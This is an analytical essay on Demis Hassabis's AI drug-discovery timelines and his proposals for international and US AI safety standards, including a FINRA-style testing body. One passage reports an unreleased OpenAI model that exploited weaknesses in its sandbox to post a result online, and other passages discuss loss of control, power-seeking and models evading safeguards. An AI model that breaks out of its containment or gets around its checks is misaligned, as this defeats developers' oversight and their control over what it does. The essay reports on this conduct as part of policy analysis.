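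Hassabis gave a date for only one of his promises for biology, clinical trials by the end of 2025. He said this would "hopefully" happen and added, "That's the plan." *AI designed drugs in trials this year, says Google DeepMind chief* (Ranger, 2025) noted that Hassabis had told the Financial Times the company was looking at cancer, heart disease and neurodegeneration.

In July 2025 Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, told Nolan (2025) that the company was hiring staff for trials and "getting very close" (*Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*). No trial had begun by the end of the year. Back at Davos on 20 January 2026, Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) described this as a delay.

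That October, 澎湃新闻 reported that several of the company's candidates, for cancer and immune disorders, were in the studies regulators require before a first human trial. The company still planned to apply for permission and start the trial before the end of the year. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) described its results as "preclinical", meaning before any tests in people. In the same announcement, Hassabis spoke of driving the first programmes "towards clinical trials". The company didn't name its first candidate or say when anyone would receive it.

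As of early December 2026, Isomorphic has announced no human trial. Hassabis missed his first deadline, and the second is less than four weeks away. In the United States, a company normally has to wait 30 days after applying before giving a new drug to anyone. Unless Isomorphic has already applied without announcing it, or plans to start in another country, it will probably miss the second deadline too.

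A delay of a year or two is common in drug development, and the company's current president, Max Jaderberg, admitted to Fortune that laboratory work had been "humbling" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC’s big bet on AI*). Still, Hassabis ran the company and was predicting only eleven months ahead, so he was better placed to get this forecast right than almost any other he made that day.

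The delay hasn't deterred investors. Isomorphic announced a $5 billion funding round in November, after one of $2.1 billion in May. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, called them the two largest rounds in biotech that year. Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson have also signed research deals. The money shows that well-informed people expect the method to work, but none of them has seen it work in a patient.

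### What faster design doesn't speed up

Even a perfect design system would speed up only part of drug development. Before a trial, researchers have to make the molecule and test its safety in animals, which under present rules takes months and alone makes "weeks" from target to clinic very unlikely. Small trials then check safety and dose, mid-sized ones look for signs that the drug works, and large ones compare it with an existing treatment or a placebo. Patients have to take the drug long enough for doctors to see what it does.

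Hassabis accepted much of this at Davos. He wanted to move the search for drugs onto computers, but said scientists would still have to validate the result in a laboratory or clinical trial, because the model's prediction is "not always correct". He also imagined an AI adjusting a drug overnight to suit one person's metabolism. If every adjusted molecule counted as a new drug, each would need its own safety tests, so this idea depends on regulators as much as on AI.

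He made a bolder claim in April 2025, when he told the American television programme 60 Minutes that AI could help bring about the end of disease, maybe within the next decade or so. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes the blog In the Pipeline for the journal Science, objected that claims like this don't account for why most drugs fail. Researchers often pick a target that turns out not to matter much in the disease, or the drug harms patients unexpectedly. Knowing the target's exact shape solves neither problem, and an AI can't learn biology from data that nobody has collected.

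Lowe is right about the ten years, as a rough calculation shows. A new drug can take up to 15 years to develop (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Fiona Marshall, the head of biomedical research at Novartis, told Fortune that AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline, but that nobody could bypass human safety trials. That would still leave ten years for the slowest drugs. To end disease by 2035, companies would have needed a programme under way for nearly every disease in 2025, and almost all of them would have to succeed, whereas about 90% of drugs that enter trials fail.

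His argument is weaker against the more modest hope that AI will lower the failure rate. Patapoutian pointed out that companies waste a lot of money on trials of drugs that bind to the wrong proteins, and better design could rule out many of them early. The little evidence so far fits both views. Bilodeau reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, but may lose that advantage in later phases. Verge Genomics used AI to find the target for a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug failed in an early trial.

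The most encouraging result comes from one of Isomorphic's rivals, Insilico Medicine. Dubach notes in *AI can now design drugs in seconds* that Insilico's rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease, had positive results in a mid-stage trial published in June 2025. Rentosertib still has to succeed in a larger trial, and Isomorphic has yet to show that any of its molecules is safe in people. Dubach thinks it plausible but unproven that better structures will help researchers predict which drugs work.

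## What has he said about risk and international standards?

Hassabis has called for international AI standards many times, but apparently not at Davos in January 2025. He makes no such call in Digital Watch's transcript of the Folding Science session. Only Patapoutian mentioned caution, saying he was excited about AI "as long as we're a little bit careful". Snyder never asked about safety, so Hassabis's silence is weak evidence of what he thought.

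He did talk about danger elsewhere in Davos that week. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *AI leaders reopen debate on risks of new technologies and Stargate project* (2025), which summarised a Financial Times report, he said it was too late to stop AI development and warned that AGI could get out of control or fall into malicious hands. He was especially concerned about open models, which anyone can download and run. Firstpost's *How Donald Trump's Stargate project has divided AI leaders over safety* (2025) summarised the same report, and neither summary mentions a proposal for standards.

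He sounded more cheerful in a Bloomberg interview. Donald Trump had just revoked Joe Biden's order requiring AI developers to share safety-test results before launching a model. Pandey (2025), in *Trump backs $500-billion AI deal, adding to WEF buzz*, quoted Hassabis as saying that the new administration would be "encouraging of tech and tech growth", but quoted nothing from him about the revoked order. Eighteen months later, Hassabis proposed something similar to the order, but with outsiders running the tests.

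Hassabis also gave Semafor an interview at Davos (Albergotti, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO on the AI long game*). The published version covers chips, digital assistants and new materials but not safety rules, though Semafor cut it for length.

### The Paris interview

Hassabis made his fullest statement of those weeks at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, when he told Axios (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. A company that spends an extra month on testing gives its rivals a month to catch up, so every company has a reason to test less than it would if the others slowed down too.

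A national law could fix this among companies in one country, but not between countries. So Hassabis said the rules have "to be international" and only work when most nations agree to them. He doubted that governments would reach such an agreement. "Just look at climate," he said. "There seems to be less cooperation." The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, which critics already thought too weak because nobody could enforce it.

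He said that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part in getting countries to cooperate, but he had no specific plan for achieving this.

The climate comparison is more discouraging than he may have intended. In a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he said he didn't expect countries to act together on climate quickly enough, and that better technology would have to solve it. That might work for climate, because people would buy cheap clean energy without a treaty. It is much less likely to work for AI safety, because a company has little reason to switch to a safer model unless it is also cheaper or more capable.

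### Two kinds of risk

Hassabis told Perrigo that he worries most about people using AI to do harm, for example by repurposing a system built to find cures so that it finds toxins, and about AI systems escaping their developers' control as they become more autonomous. In India in February 2026, he said of this second danger that more independent systems might do "things that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them" (Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*).

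The risk of misuse depends mainly on who has access to AI. Hassabis wants to give researchers powerful tools while keeping those tools from criminals and hostile governments, and he called doing both "a really hard conundrum". Open models make this harder because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

Loss of control is mainly a research problem. Developers need to understand what a system is doing and build guardrails that it can't remove, even if it is very capable and improving itself. Restricting access wouldn't help much, since the developers might lose control. Better control wouldn't prevent misuse, because a terrorist could also use a system that follows instructions perfectly.

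Perrigo asked whether AI systems would seek power by default or only in unlikely extreme cases. Hassabis answered that nobody knows, since winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, disagree about it. He thought the systems might be easier to control than pessimists expect, but that the risk was still significant and researchers should measure it before the systems arrive. This is a sensible answer, though he again gave no probability.

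He thinks both risks call for international standards, because a system built in one country can affect people everywhere. These standards would cover how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them, and how people use them.

### From CERN to minimum standards

Hassabis had once hoped for much closer cooperation. In October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he told the Guardian that countries could start with a scientific panel like the one that reviews climate research for governments. After that, he wanted an equivalent of CERN for AI safety, and perhaps one day an agency that audits AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. By 2025 he was also suggesting a CERN for AGI itself.

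CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states jointly fund it, and physicists from many countries share its machines and publish their results. A similar laboratory for AGI would let researchers take the last and most dangerous steps toward it together, which would remove much of the reason to race.

One weakness of the comparison is that AI companies have spent vast sums on methods they want to keep secret, whereas nobody expects to make a fortune from a new particle, so countries lose little by sharing the discovery. The companies were also becoming more secretive. In January 2026 Hassabis told Semafor that AI was running into limits on how fast it could accelerate, and *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) listed a pullback in open research among those limits. Albergotti suggested that the limits might act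 as natural guardrails, but the secrecy would also make a shared laboratory harder to set up.

In June 2025 Hassabis said that cooperation on regulation was "difficult" to achieve "in today's geopolitical context", according to AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025). At Davos in January 2026, he and Amodei both stressed cooperation on safety standards, according to Digital Watch's summary of their session. A month later, in India, he asked for some international cooperation "or maybe at least minimum standards". That sounds like a fallback, since countries could agree on a few basic requirements without sharing a laboratory or passing the same laws.

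### The July 2026 proposal

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published a much more detailed plan. He said it was urgent because AGI was probably only a few years away and the American government had just shown that it had no settled way to handle a dangerous model. In June an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

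In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a Standards Body to test frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. AI companies would probably provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and he told Axios that most members should be independent. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

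The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above set thresholds would count as frontier-class, whatever country it came from and whether it was open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would then test whether a frontier model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards.

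Hassabis suggested updating the tests every quarter or so. The AI companies would help design them at first, but he wanted the body to eventually write its own and keep them secret. Otherwise a company could train its model to pass the tests without making it safer.

Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported this as at least 30 days, which turns a maximum into a minimum. Under Hassabis's wording, a company could share its model a week before release and still be taking part.

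Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would be a real power, but Hassabis didn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. He also mentioned, only briefly, that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies "if deemed necessary". This goes further than anything else in the plan and most directly addresses the race he described in Paris.

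The plan deals better with misuse than with loss of control. Most criminals can't use a model until a company releases it, so a test just before release is early enough. A model that escapes its developers' control could do damage before then. Kahn described an unreleased OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions during internal testing, including one to post a result on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the result. A test 30 days before release would have come too late. Hassabis did want companies to keep strong internal security, but the body would only encourage it.

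### Would a FINRA for AI work?

Kahn reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal and that Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also saw merit in it, although he had generally opposed regulating technology. Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a body of this kind. Amodei wanted a government agency with the power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates American aviation. He and Hassabis agreed that someone should have that power, and they disagreed mainly about who it should be.

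FINRA's record is a reason to worry. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, according to SLCG Economic Consulting, which thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it isn't neutral. But Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, also complained that its fines were too low, and said that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules.

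The conflict of interest could be worse in AI. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can risk annoying one, while a body funded by perhaps half a dozen AI companies would depend heavily on each. It would also have to recruit many of its experts from those companies. An independent majority on the board would help, as would a law requiring the companies to pay whether or not they liked the results.

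Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety organisation, objected to making the tests voluntary at first. He understood the practical case for it but wanted a clear and precise plan for making them compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. His objection seems right, since Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running "before year-end" but set no date for when it could stop a release.

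### Is wrong regulation worse than none?

In October 2026 Hassabis sounded less eager for rules. According to 澎湃新闻's summary of his Wall Street Journal interview, he believes that rushing to legislate before people fully understand a technology almost always produces the wrong regulation, and that the wrong regulation is worse than none.

This fits the July plan better than it first seems, because the plan starts without compulsory rules, lets experts change the tests every few months, and makes the tests compulsory only after they have worked. Hassabis had also wanted flexible rules for years. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, a set of notes on an earlier interview, records him asking for "nimble" regulation. He told AFP in 2025 that it should be "smart" and "adaptable". McDowell reported that he told an audience at Stanford in 2026 that it should be "fleet-footed".

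But he drew different conclusions from uncertainty. In July he argued that nobody knows what will happen and the stakes are high, so society should act urgently but carefully. In October he argued that people don't understand the technology well enough, so they shouldn't rush to legislate. Both can be good advice if there is plenty of time. By October, though, he expected AGI within two to three years, and he had written in July that AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of it. If legislators wait until they fully understand AI, AGI may arrive before they act.

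The October remark is also too sweeping, because whether it holds depends on how the regulation is wrong. A useless 30-day test would delay a company by up to a month and take up some staff time. A test that led everyone to believe a dangerous model was safe could well be worse than no test, and a law that locked in this year's benchmarks for a decade could well be worse than no law. The July plan would keep the tests up to date, but it offers less protection against false reassurance, particularly while the companies help design the tests.

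### Urging caution while competing

At Davos in 2025, LeCun attacked AI leaders who warn about AI while building it. Firstpost reported that he accused both Hassabis and Amodei of hypocrisy. In the fuller quotation in Ukrainska Pravda, he called the position "a little bit two-faced" but named only Amodei. He asked why anyone who thought AI's risks were about as large as its benefits would keep working on it. LeCun had a stake in the argument because he worked for Meta, which was then releasing large open models. The analyst Carmi Levy made a similar complaint about the July plan, calling it a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry racing ahead regardless of the harm.

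Taken together, several interviews suggest that Hassabis thinks AI is coming anyway and the world needs it. He said at Davos that it was too late to stop AI. He told Perrigo that he would be very worried about society if AI weren't on its way, and compared it to the cavalry arriving. On this view, a careful laboratory that dropped out would leave the work to less careful ones.

This is a reasonable defence, but every competitor can use it, including the careless ones. It also makes earlier promises easy to give up. When Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis obtained a pledge that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. Google has since dropped the pledge and sells AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. Perrigo asked him whether he had compromised to build AGI.

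"No, I don't think so," Hassabis replied. He said the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not win out, and that open models had made much of the technology available to everyone. He also thought DeepMind had a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity. These are serious reasons, and defending computer networks is very different from building weapons. But the original pledge covered all military use, and he accepted its end partly because of competition between countries, a pressure he had warned about in Paris.

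His proposal could still be right. If racing pushes even sincere people to take risks, the case for rules that bind everyone is stronger. But all this suggests that outsiders should judge Google by what it agrees to do. The voluntary stage of the July plan contained little that was new. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* pointed out that the US government was already pressing companies to submit models a month before release.

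### An American body for the whole world

In Paris, Hassabis said the rules must be international, but in July he proposed an American organisation. ITPro asked why China would listen to it. A month earlier, the Chinese government had called for a global AI organisation open to every country, rather than one led by the United States.

Hassabis replied to this in the essay. He called the American body "a strong starting point" for shared standards and hoped it would push other countries towards an agreement. He argued that the United States could go first because of its economic and technical strength. Once the tests became compulsory, a foreign company would have to pass them to reach American customers.

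Kahn thought this could work for commercial models and compared it to medicines, where many countries rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions. But a government that builds a model for its own army doesn't need American customers, and neither does a developer who puts an open model online for free. Hassabis told Axios that open models might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

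So the July plan would slow the race among companies that sell in America much more than the race between governments. It is probably still better than waiting for a treaty, given how little countries agreed on in Paris. But starting in America could also make a treaty harder to reach if China sees the tests as a way for its main rival to decide which models the world may use.

### What Google agreed to in September 2026

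On 29 September 2026 Google and other AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

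These steps overlap only partly with Hassabis's plan, though both involve "minimum standards." He wanted countries to share minimum standards for AI, and an independent body to test each frontier model before release. The January standards will come from one country and apply to how companies manage themselves. An auditor could find that Google had followed all its procedures without learning whether its newest model could help someone make a biological weapon.

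The accord goes further on auditing than Hassabis, who had left it mostly to a future network of outside firms. Bengio wanted auditing from the start. The accord also covers what happens inside the companies, where a test just before release would miss an accident like OpenAI's. But the companies will choose their own auditors, which creates much the same conflict of interest as FINRA's funding, and neither deadline gives anyone the power to stop a release.
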